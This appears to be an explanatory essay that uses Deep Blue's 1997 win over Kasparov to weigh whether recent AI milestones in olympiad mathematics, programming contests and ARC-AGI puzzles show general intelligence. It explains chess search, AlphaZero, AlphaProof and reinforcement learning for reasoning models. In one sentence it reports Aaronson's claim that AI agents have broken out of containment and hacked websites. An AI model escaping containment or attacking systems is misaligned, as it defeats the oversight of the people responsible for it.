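# The chess precedent in arguments over whether AI milestones show general intelligence

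## What happened in chess, and what it was expected to show

On 11 May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, resigned the last game of a six-game match against Deep Blue, a computer IBM had built that could do nothing except play chess. He lost the match 3½ to 2½. Computers had beaten grandmasters before. The first such win came in 1977, in a game with five minutes a side, and the first at the slow pace of serious tournaments came eleven years later, as Hsu recounts in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999). Until 1997 no machine had won a match against the reigning champion at that pace.

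AI systems have since reached milestones in olympiad mathematics, programming contests and abstract puzzles. People disagree about whether these results are signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do, or learn to do, the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Both sides cite the Deep Blue match to support their view.

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of AGI. Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a popular history of the field, describes AGI as a program that could learn to complete any task. It imagines Deep Blue's programmers asking the machine, after the match, to identify a face in a photograph, and the machine succeeding. The same article reports a looser view from the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who said in 2009 that general intelligence requires only "achieving complex goals in complex environments". A chess program does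 rather well by Goertzel's standard but cannot pass the photograph test. Systems like Deep Blue, which perform well on one kind of task and cannot do others, are usually called narrow systems.

### Why chess looked like a test of intelligence

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought chess was a good starting point for machine intelligence. The rules define exactly which moves are legal and what counts as winning, and the game's separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. Shannon (1950) also argued in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that, because most people believe skilful chess requires thought, a machine that played well would make them either admit that mechanized thinking is possible or "further restrict" their concept of thinking.

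In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence, and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The reasoning was that people who play chess well plan, judge, remember and learn, and use the same abilities for everything else, so a machine that plays as well should need something like those abilities too.

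The three added a reservation in the same passage. Somebody might find a device that worked as differently from a human chess player as a wheel does from a leg. It might be very simple, and might play excellent chess while teaching us nothing about human thought. They thought such a device would be worth finding, but saw no sign of one.

Their own chess program, which they finished that year, tried to imitate how people think about chess, as did other early programs. It combined a step-by-step search for good moves with rules of thumb that reduced the number of moves to explore, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*. In the late 1970s a program called Chess 4.5 showed that raw speed might work better than imitation, and by the early 1980s Belle, a chess machine with purpose-built circuits, had become the first program to reach the rank of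 national master. Hsu, who designed the chips in Deep Blue, began in the mid-1980s by asking what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster.

Meanwhile, chess was still seen as a test of intelligence. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, a study of contests between people and game programs, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) conclude that people had to some extent treated skill at chess as a measure of intelligence in both humans and computers. They also note that Deep Blue's designers, in their technical account of the machine, refrained from speculating about what it meant for the future of AI.

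### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue's method has two main parts, search and an evaluation function. Search means generating many possible continuations and choosing among them by a score or a check. The evaluation function is the rule that scores a position during the search. Alan Turing proposed this pairing for chess in a 1952 paper, and Deep Blue still used it, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs. Plaat worked on such programs for his thesis and remembers being puzzled that two functions together could find good moves by themselves, which led him to ask, "Could intelligence be so simple?"

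The search works on a game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move leads to a new position, and each reply leads to another. (Programmers call a single move by either player a ply, or half-move.) If a computer could follow every branch to the end of the game, it would need no judgement. It would mark each finished game +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, then carry the marks back up the tree. A position is worth as much as the best position reachable from it if the computer is to move, and as much as the worst if the opponent is to move, since the opponent will choose that one. This procedure, called minimax, gives the perfect move.

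Chess is far too large for this, as Shannon saw. He proposed that the computer stop after a limited number of moves and put an estimate in place of the missing result. The estimate is the job of the evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how a conventional program computes it, taking as their example Stockfish, a leading program of the 2010s, and they note that Deep Blue had a very similar architecture. Experts write down features of a position that matter, such as the pieces each side has, the safety of the king, the pawn structure and the freedom of the pieces to move. Each feature φ gets a weight w, and the score is the weighted sum:

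v = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + …

Programs usually express the result in pawns, so +1 means roughly a pawn ahead. A sum like this is badly misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side has just taken a queen and is about to lose its own. Programs therefore keep searching captures, and sometimes checks, past the normal limit until the position is quiet, and only then score it. In an early measurement that Hsu cites, this extra step, called quiescence search, helped as much as looking four half-moves deeper.

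A third device, alpha-beta pruning, lets a chess program skip most of its search. Suppose the program considers a move that leaves its queen undefended. Once it finds that the opponent can take the queen, it can drop the move without examining the opponent's other replies, because one refutation is enough. Before dropping it, the program must check all its own answers to the capture, in case one wins the queen back. The saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. It can search about twice as deep with the same amount of computation if it always tries the best move first, but it saves nothing if it always tries the worst first.

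Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. If a player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, a customary round figure for chess, looking d half-moves ahead without pruning means scoring 35 to the power d positions. Ideal pruning cuts this to roughly twice the square root of that number, because only every second level of the tree branches fully.

| Half-moves ahead | Positions without pruning | Positions with ideal pruning |
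|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 2,449 |
| 7 | 64 billion | 1.5 million |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 billion |
| 13 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 66 billion |
| 14 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 129 billion |

Searching 36 billion positions without pruning reaches a depth of about 7 half-moves. If pruning doubles the depth, the search reaches about 14, though the exact count in the table gives a little under 13. In the 1997 match, the ordinary search reached about 12, by Hsu's account, and went as far as about 40 half-moves along forcing lines, where each move leaves the opponent little choice. The machine spent much of its time on those lines and on quiescence search, so 12 is close to what we would expect from these estimates.

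Deep Blue's speed came from special hardware. It was an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors that controlled 480 chips, which could only play chess. Each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and a general-purpose computer would have needed up to 40,000 instructions for each position. In a search 12 half-moves deep, one processor handled the first four, all 30 shared the next four, and the chips did the last four. There were so many positions at that depth that the chips examined more than 99 percent of the total.

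Most of those positions were absurd, because the search followed every move, including terrible ones. No grandmaster could think about chess this way. Hsu estimates that in such a search, one side is ahead by more than a pawn in 60 to 90 percent of the final positions.

### What Deep Blue could not do

Speed alone had not been enough to beat Kasparov in 1996. An earlier version of Deep Blue was level with him after four games, but he then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two easily. Hsu observes that people learn during a match, while computers of the time hardly did. For the rematch, his team gave priority to putting as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chips over further gains in speed, and made the weights in the evaluation function adjustable from software. During the 1997 match, the engineers did the adapting themselves by watching the machine play and changing the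 weights between games.

They also had to add knowledge that no chess book contains. A chess computer optimizes exactly what its programmers tell it to, which sometimes leads to a move so strange that nobody had thought to warn against it. Hsu explains that "computers have no common sense". Deep Blue used stored databases for openings and endgames.

This design made Deep Blue a superb chess player but was no use for anything else. Its chips generated chess moves and scored chess positions, so engineers would have had to design new chips and write a new evaluation function to make it play Go or shogi (Japanese chess). It could not work out the rules of a game from examples or explain a move in words. Silver and colleagues wrote that chess programs of this type "cannot be generalised to other problems without significant human effort". Deep Blue was a special-purpose program, meaning a narrow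 system built or trained to pass one particular test. It won as the kind of device that Newell, Shaw and Simon had mentioned and set aside.

### AlphaZero, which learned its own evaluation

Twenty years later DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, removed most of the human chess knowledge. Its program AlphaZero still combined search with an evaluation function, but the evaluation came from a self-taught neural network. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. It starts with random settings and plays against itself, using a search to pick the moves. After each game, training shifts the estimates towards the actual result and the move probabilities towards the moves that the search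 rated highest. This is reinforcement learning, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. Here the reward is the result of the game.

After about nine hours of training on thousands of specialized processors, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, because its network directed the search to the few moves worth considering. The same learning algorithm also mastered shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Each network was as narrow as Deep Blue, and the one that played chess could not play Go. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose critique Canaan and colleagues summarize, pointed out that the system could not even handle a variation of its own game without further training.

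### The systems and tests in the present argument

Most of the systems in the present dispute are language models, which are neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve problems. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, in this later training, to write out long intermediate working before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, which works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check the answer automatically. Examples include playing chess, where the rules determine who won, writing a program that comes with tests, and writing a formal proof, in a language strict enough for software to check every step. The three kinds of test at issue differ in how verifiable they are.

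The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours per day. The problems come from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They need little advanced mathematics, but contestants have to find an idea that no standard method supplies. Contestants write a proof for each problem, and graders award it up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. A competent reader has to check a proof written in ordinary prose, unless a person or program first translates the problem and the proof into a formal language that software can check.

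Computers mark the entries in programming contests. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the best-known one for universities, teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to work on about a dozen problems. Each problem describes a task and sets limits on running time and memory. The contest's computer runs each submitted program on test data that the team has not seen, and the program counts only if it passes every test. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, with ties broken by time, and each rejected attempt at a problem they later solve adds a penalty. Teams can test a program on their own cases before they submit it.

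François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, by contrast designed the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test for machines. He introduced the first set in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new skill, rather than how much it has practised an old one. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by reflecting a shape or filling in each enclosed area. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce its partner, with every cell correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw on notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, so schooling and a large store of facts should help little. The second set keeps this format but has harder rules. The third, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the still grids with small interactive games that have no instructions, and the player has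 to work out the controls and the goal by trying things.

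## The arguments from chess, for and against

People usually bring Deep Blue into arguments about newer AI tests for one of three reasons. Some say its match proved that a machine can pass a hard test of thinking and still be narrow, so a gold medal in mathematics need not mean much. Others point out that chess stopped counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine had mastered it, and they suspect critics of dismissing every new result in the same way. Mathematicians have recently used the match as a name for the moment when machines overtake people in a field.

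### Skill without general ability

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes the fullest case for doubting that skill at chess shows general intelligence. Chollet starts from Allen Newell's 1973 description of how people play chess. They reason, search, perceive, remember and plan, and they learn in several ways, including from books. Researchers assumed that a program would need the same abilities to win. Chollet agrees that people use these abilities, and that anyone who has them can learn chess and much else. But he argues that a machine can reach the same skill by a shortcut unrelated to human thought, as Deep Blue did, and that its skill is then no evidence of what else it can do.

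Chollet thinks skill at chess is evidence of general ability in a person, because nobody is born with it and a strong player must have learned the game using an ability that would also serve for other things. With a machine, somebody else may have worked out how to play. The intelligence behind a hand-written program is the engineer's, and Chollet considers the program itself no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

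AlphaZero seems to escape this objection, since it taught itself. Chollet replies that developers can produce skill with training data just as they can with built-in knowledge. He describes a program that hardly generalizes. It stores each situation from its training with a good action, and in a new situation it repeats the action stored with the most similar one. With unlimited examples it could master any video game, but it would still be useless for anything else. Chess has about 10⁴⁰ legal positions, according to Kasparov's 2010 essay in *The New York Review of Books*, so nobody could fill such a store for it. Nobody could list all possible olympiad problems either, so a system that solves new ones must generalize to some extent, and Chollet wants to know how far.

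His example from practice is OpenAI Five, a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players, though it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

A trained system can learn a shortcut that its developers never intended. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant with high accuracy. Photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler, and the network was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained one.

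Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks. The definition accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how much the new tasks differed from those it had already met. If two beginners know equally little about chess, and one reaches master strength after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent by this definition. Deep Blue has almost no intelligence by this definition, because its engineers supplied its skill in advance. A single task can demonstrate intelligence in this sense only if the task is to learn many unfamiliar skills. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles with that in mind.

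Kasparov came to a similar view of Deep Blue, the machine that beat him. In the 2010 essay he wrote that it was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is. Unlike Chollet, he also doubts that skill at chess is a sign of general intelligence in people. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017), he allowed that one could call Deep Blue intelligent if one went by its output, which was grandmaster-level chess, but he himself called it "anything but intelligent". Brute force was enough to win at chess, he said, once the hardware, databases and algorithms were good enough.

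Kasparov has since extended the argument to current AI. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, August 2026) excerpts a *Washington Post* interview in which he says that brute computing force now rules the field. He also says that chess and calculation, which people find hard, proved fairly easy for machines, while things a toddler does without effort, such as walking or recognizing a face, proved extremely difficult. Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek text of a conversation with the journalist Damir Marusic, reports Kasparov's view that the previous six months had confirmed his long-held belief that human and machine intelligence differ in kind.

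These remarks do not rule out a very capable machine. In September, Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*, granted that AI can now "do a lot more than embarrass a Russian chess player". A machine that matched the full range of human intellect would be an AGI no matter how differently it thought. Kasparov's examples of what is hard for machines are only partial evidence against such a machine. Walking is not an intellectual task, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that a vision model exceeded the estimated human level at classifying objects in 2015.

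Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis apply reasoning like Chollet's to the olympiad, without mentioning chess, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025). They call the two gold-medal scores of 2025 "awfully impressive" but note that neither company had explained how its system worked or why it did so much better than earlier ones. OpenAI said only that it had used new general-purpose techniques. Without more information, Marcus and Davis see little reason to believe that these techniques would work on any other kind of problem. They also find that OpenAI's proofs read like the mutterings of a mathematician unused to public speaking, whereas language models normally write smooth prose. They therefore suspect that the system was not a standard language model, and doubt that it would have the usual breadth of one.

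### What the shortcut argument leaves open

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, explains the logic behind these doubts. To argue that a general system would pass the test, that this system passed, and that it must therefore be general is to commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. The inference is invalid because a method that works only on this test could have produced the same result.

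A puzzle that Roitblat discusses shows how two methods can give the same answer even though one applies to more problems. A checkerboard has 32 black squares and 32 red ones. Two red squares at opposite corners are removed, and the task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. Or one can notice that a domino always covers one black square and one red, while the board now has 32 black squares and only 30 red. Trying every arrangement settles the question only for this board, while the colour argument also settles it for larger boards and helps with many other tiling puzzles. A grader who saw only the answer "no" could not tell which method had produced it.

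The same logic limits what the sceptics can conclude. Deep Blue's use of a shortcut does not show that a language model passed a different test by one. We know about Deep Blue's shortcut because its engineers described the machine and because it could do nothing except play chess. Critics need similar evidence about the newer systems. In 2019, Chollet judged the neural networks of the time to be similar in principle to his program with the store of examples. He added that later ones might generalize more strongly, though high scores alone would not show it. Marcus and Davis also presented their doubts as open questions, such as whether the olympiad systems could handle scientific problems and whether the special training had made them worse at anything else.

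Their more definite judgements have held up less well. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, which they dismissed as "pure fantasy". Fourteen months after the olympiad, an OpenAI model apparently solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, though how much humans helped is disputed.

Roitblat draws a closer parallel between chess programs and language models. Engineers reduced chess to searching a tree, which computers could already do. He argues that developers of language models have likewise reduced every problem to learning patterns in language. People still choose the training data, design the network and decide which problems to work on, and the machine only adjusts its settings. I think the reduction is the right thing to look at, but the parallel is loose because text, unlike a tree of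 chess moves, describes almost everything that people do.

People also disagree about whether it matters how efficiently a system learns. A company that needs legal research may not care that its system had to read more than a lawyer could in a thousand lifetimes. Such a system might qualify as AGI under a definition based only on what a system can do, but it might still do badly by Chollet's standard. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done. He worries about situations that the developers did not plan for, which are common in driving and household work. A system that needs vast experience for each skill will tend to fail in them.

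### The charge of moving the goalposts

Many people responded to Deep Blue as Shannon had foreseen, by narrowing their idea of thinking. Scientific American wrote that chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion". The historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, described a chorus of critics who said "that's not thinking" about each new feat of programming. The "AI effect" is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

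According to the magazine's summary, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thinks vanity leads people to redefine real intelligence whenever a machine meets the old definition, and to call the machine's new ability mechanical so that humanity stays special. Hofstadter had a stake in the matter because, as Roitblat recounts, he had argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence.

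*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists four abilities that people once treated as signs of intelligence but stopped treating that way after machines overtook them: arithmetic, memory, chess and theorem proving. Theorem proving now looks out of place on that list, because Marcus and Davis, writing in 2025, could name only one theorem of even moderate importance that an AI system had proved on its own, in 1996. People had stopped treating theorem proving as a sign of intelligence before machines were very good at it, and its status is now in dispute again.

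Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, makes this charge most forcefully. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that twenty years ago he and other sceptics said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, or when AI solved major problems in mathematics. He writes that both have now happened and that the sceptics have just named some further feat to wait for, which he calls a shell game. As a test, he imagines sending the news of September 2026 back to 2006. He is sure he would have taken it for the start of a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, and he thinks honesty requires him to say the same now. His argument does not use Deep Blue, and he dates the first signs to AlphaGo, the Go program that DeepMind built a decade ago.

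His test usefully holds people to a standard they set before they knew the result, but chess shows that the standard itself can be wrong. If Newell, Shaw and Simon had known in 1958 that Deep Blue would beat Kasparov in 1997, they could have concluded that a machine would by then have reached the core of human intellect. They would have been mistaken, because chess was a poor standard. Anyone who had adopted it should have publicly admitted in 1997 that they were wrong about chess, not that Deep Blue was intelligent. Critics who change their standard after a machine meets it are inconsistent, but their inconsistency doesn't make the machine's intelligence general.

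Aaronson's examples include mathematics, programming and agents that act on their own, and most come from language models and systems built on them, whereas Deep Blue only played chess. This difference is substantial, but it is evidence of breadth and would count just as much if no critic had ever changed position.

Chollet thinks the complaint comes from confusing a process with its product. The intelligence needed to create a chess program came from the researchers. In people, the process and the product go together, because whoever has the skill also did the learning. On this account, critics were right to say "that's not thinking" of a chess program, even if they had expected something else beforehand.

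Some objections to treating chess as a test of general intelligence predate Deep Blue. Newell, Shaw and Simon had published their reservation about chess by 1958. Chollet contrasts two early definitions of AI. Under Marvin Minsky's, from 1968, AI means machines that perform tasks which would require intelligence if people did them. Deep Blue met that definition, but it did not meet the other, a paraphrase of John McCarthy, which requires machines to do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

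Schaul and colleagues, who complained about the shifting consensus, had no wish to restore chess to its old place. Researchers used to argue that progress in so complex a game would yield techniques for real problems, they write, and their verdict is "well, no". They start instead from a formula that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007 for the intelligence Υ of a system π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π)

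The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, which may be a game, a maze or any other setting with rewards. V is the total reward the system can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. Chess is only one of infinitely many environments, and a program that plays only chess gets almost no reward in the others.

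Nobody can calculate this sum, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Schaul and colleagues proposed estimating it from a random sample of games, with a practice period in each before scoring. People who ask today whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game are applying a standard that was in print by 2011.

### A Deep Blue moment for mathematics

In 2025, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compared AI's progress in mathematics with Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. He told Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that chess computers got good and then got better, and that when Deep Blue won, one could say that "now something interesting has happened". He thought mathematics had not yet reached that point, and would reach it when a computer proved a theorem that no human can prove. In his view, the systems of the time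 were doing things that people already knew how to do.

In September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, wrote "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" after OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. He called for a "serious and unhurried discussion" of what mathematicians should do next.

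Both men compare machines with the best people at one activity. A program that could prove theorems and do nothing else would meet Buzzard's condition, just as Deep Blue met the equivalent condition in chess. Buckmaster could therefore be entirely right about mathematics without settling the question of AGI.

It is also harder to tell when such a moment has arrived in mathematics than in chess, where a match has a score. One can establish that no human has proved a theorem, but hardly that no human can, and in this case two human mathematicians had devised the approach the proof relies on. Even in chess, the boundary was less sharp than the date suggests. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that contests between people and machines were interesting only from 1994 to 2004, because the computers were too weak before that and too strong afterwards. In 2003, six years after losing to Deep Blue, he drew two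 matches against programs running on commercially available machines.

One could object that superiority in mathematics would be a sign of something general, because mathematics is so much wider than chess. Live Science points out that chess is finite, while mathematical problems have unlimited range and variety. The objection has some force, but it depends on superiority across mathematics, which a single theorem does not establish. In the same article, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, says that computers have made whole fields of mathematics routine before, and people moved on to harder problems.

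Writers easily shift from one meaning of the precedent to the other. Scientific American's podcast *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) opens with Deep Blue and the question of whether machines can outthink us. Its guest, the reporter Joseph Howlett, then discusses whether AI can advance mathematical research. He says that olympiad gold reveals little about that because olympiad problems are more like homework than research. His answer concerns usefulness in one field, and someone could accept it whatever their view of general intelligence.

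### How much a pass should change one's mind

The dispute over shortcuts and goalposts is mainly about how strongly passing a test should count as evidence. The arithmetic below uses illustrative figures, since nobody has measured the actual rates.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general, meaning that they meet the full-range definition of AGI. A system picked at random then has a 10% chance of being general. If 90% of the general systems and 5% of the others pass a certain test, 90 general systems and 45 others pass, so a system that passes has a 67% chance of being general.

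Then somebody finds a shortcut that lets 90% of the other systems pass as well. Now 90 general systems and 810 others pass. Passing is no longer evidence of generality, because a system that passes has the same 10% chance of being general as it had before the test.

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate among general systems divided by the pass rate among the rest. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. In the example, the initial chance of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The ratio was at first 90/5, or 18, which raised those odds to 2 to 1. After the shortcut the ratio was 1, so a pass left the odds unchanged.

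A test can have a high ratio for people and a low one for machines, because people cannot use the machine's shortcut. No grandmaster could search the way Deep Blue did. The Yale Review essay makes a similar point about examinations such as the bar exam, which rest on the assumption that the candidate has not memorized large parts of the internet. The ratio can also fall after a test becomes famous, because developers put money and effort into passing it and a larger number of narrow systems pass.

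The complaint about moving goalposts is partly fair. In the original example, 10 general systems and 855 others fail the test, so a failure cuts the chance that a system is general from 10% to about 1%. If a failure lowers that chance, the rules of probability require that a pass raise it, so a critic who cites every failure as evidence against generality can't consistently dismiss every success.

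Critics can reasonably lower their estimate of a test after a machine passes it if they have learned something new about the test. Finding a shortcut is a good reason, and it justified demoting chess as a test of general intelligence. Merely understanding how the machine works is not a reason, because people could also come to understand how a generally intelligent system works.

Several milestones together ought to be stronger evidence of general intelligence than one. Suppose there are three tests, and 90% of general systems pass each one, compared with 30% of other systems. A general system is then three times as likely to pass a given test, so one pass raises the chance that a system is general from 10% to 25%. If the tests are independent, a general system is 27 times as likely to pass all three, and three passes raise the chance from 10% to 75%.

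But a system may pass all three tests for the same reason. Answers in olympiad mathematics, programming contests and abstract puzzles can all be checked to some degree. Suppose training that relies on automatic checks enables a system to pass all three, and 30% of non-general systems have had that training. Those systems pass every test, and the other non-general systems pass none. If 90% of general systems pass all three, as before, the second and third passes add no evidence, and the chance that the system is general stays at 25%. If the tests overlap only partly, the chance is higher than 25% but lower than it would be if the tests were independent.

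| Illustrative case | General systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance of generality after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, hard to pass by a shortcut | 90% | 5% | 67% |
| The same test after someone finds a shortcut | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| One easier test | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Three such tests, independent | 73% pass all three | 2.7% pass all three | 75% |
| Three such tests, one shared cause | 90% pass all three | 30% pass all three | 25% |

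Dividing systems into general and non-general is crude, because the non-general group includes both Deep Blue and any system that can do a great many things but falls short of the full human range. Such broad systems pass many tests, so a long list of passes is better evidence that a system is unlike Deep Blue than that it is an AGI.

To replace the invented figures with real evidence, one first has to ask whether a special-purpose program could pass the same test. If it could, the pass rate among non-general systems is high, and a pass means little by itself. One then has to find out how this system passed, since it may not have used the special-purpose method. A solver may see the colour argument on the checkerboard, for example, even though a program could try every arrangement instead. Finally, one can look at what else the system does, above all on tasks that its developers did not train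 it for and that no automatic check can score, which Deep Blue would have failed when it beat Kasparov.

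## How the systems that reached the milestones work

Deep Blue's engineers published the design of their machine, including its chips, so anyone could see how it won. The companies behind the recent milestones have disclosed much less. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own papers and announcements, which describe the general method but usually omit the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used.

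The results come from two quite different designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which came close to an olympiad gold medal in 2024, searches for a proof much as a chess program searches for a move. The reasoning models that reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 write their proofs in ordinary language, and models of the same kind have since won programming contests.

### AlphaProof and the game of proof

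AlphaProof works in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A Lean proof begins with a goal, the statement to prove. The user enters commands called tactics, and each one either settles a goal or replaces it with others that should be easier. Lean rejects any tactic that breaks the rules of logic, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Proving a theorem this way resembles a one-player game in which the open goals are the position and the tactics are the moves.

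Google DeepMind's announcement, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 but has kept the code and data closed, as Kripner and Straka (2026) note in *NanoProof*. They built and released in full a small-scale version of the design, with a search that closely follows AlphaProof's.

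To prove that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, the program can try the tactic of induction, which replaces this goal with two others. It must show that the formula holds for n = 0, and that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. A neural network estimates how many steps each goal still needs, say one for the case n = 0 and four for the other. The depth of a proof is the length of its longest branch, so the proof by induction should be five steps deep, counting the induction itself. If another tactic leaves a single goal that the network estimates needs seven more steps, that route should be eight steps deep, so induction scores better.

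The hardest goal a tactic leaves determines the tactic's value, because every goal needs a proof. Minimax in chess uses the same calculation, where the opponent's best reply determines a move's value.

The search starts from the theorem and repeatedly follows the most promising branch to a goal it has not yet expanded. Each time, the network generates several tactics for that goal, and Lean runs them at once and discards the ones that fail. The estimates for the new goals then pass back up the tree and may change which branch looks best. A chess program must commit to a move and then search again from the new position, but a prover of this type runs one search for the whole theorem, so it can return to an early goal and try tactics that the network did not generate the first time.

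The moves are less like those in chess, where the rules determine a complete list of legal moves. A tactic is a piece of text that may contain any formula, so Lean can check a tactic but cannot list every possible one, and the network has to generate candidates. In one training run of NanoProof, the network repeated tactics at 32% of the points in the search tree, which left fewer distinct choices, and 18% of the otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal that the search was already trying to prove.

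AlphaZero practiced by playing against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. A theorem prover needs problems to practice on, and people have written few in formal languages. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts AlphaProof's general training set at 80 million problems. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the statements and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. A faulty translation does little harm, because AlphaProof can still practice by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statement. Kripner and Straka's program gives less weight to theorems that it always proves or has never proved, which keeps its practice near the limit of its ability.

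AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, whereas AlphaZero did not train during matches. AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems, searched for proofs and learned from the ones it found, until it had a full solution.

At the 2024 olympiad AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, including the hardest of the six, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points of 42, one short of gold, and left both combinatorics problems unsolved. The systems had much easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on them, while students work in sessions of 4.5 hours.

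It is hard to say how much of AlphaProof's success comes from its chess-like search. On MiniF2F, a standard set of formal olympiad and undergraduate problems, NanoProof proves 50.8% of the test problems in 16 tries at each, with less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. Seed-Prover, which has a large language model write proofs as text and makes heavy use of Lean's feedback, proves 99.6%. The large models begin with far more training, so Kripner and Straka do not conclude that tree search is obsolete and leave open which approach would do better with equal resources. DeepMind has since moved some way towards language models. Its newer AlphaProof Nexus combines agents built on Gemini with Lean, which checks their proofs, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026), an essay on AI in scientific research.

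### How reasoning models learn

Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Both were general-purpose reasoning models, Reuters reported in *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (The Express Tribune, 2025). They read the problems in the same form as the students and wrote their proofs in prose, without the formal proof language Lean.

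A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program draws the next token according to those probabilities. The first stage of training adjusts the probabilities to fit a vast amount of existing text. After this stage, a model can write something that looks like a proof but may not be correct.

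Reinforcement learning then trains the model to reach correct answers. The developers give the model a problem with a known answer and have it write several attempts, each with long working. Suppose it writes eight, and software finds that two end in the right answer. In a common scheme, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the training program subtracts the average, here 0.25, from each score. Each right attempt ends up with +0.75 and each wrong one with −0.25. Training then makes every token of the right attempts slightly more likely and every token of the wrong attempts slightly less likely.

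Nobody grades the individual steps. A habit such as checking a calculation becomes more common because it turns up more often in attempts that succeed. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore requires problems that the model solves only some of the time, as AlphaProof's training does.

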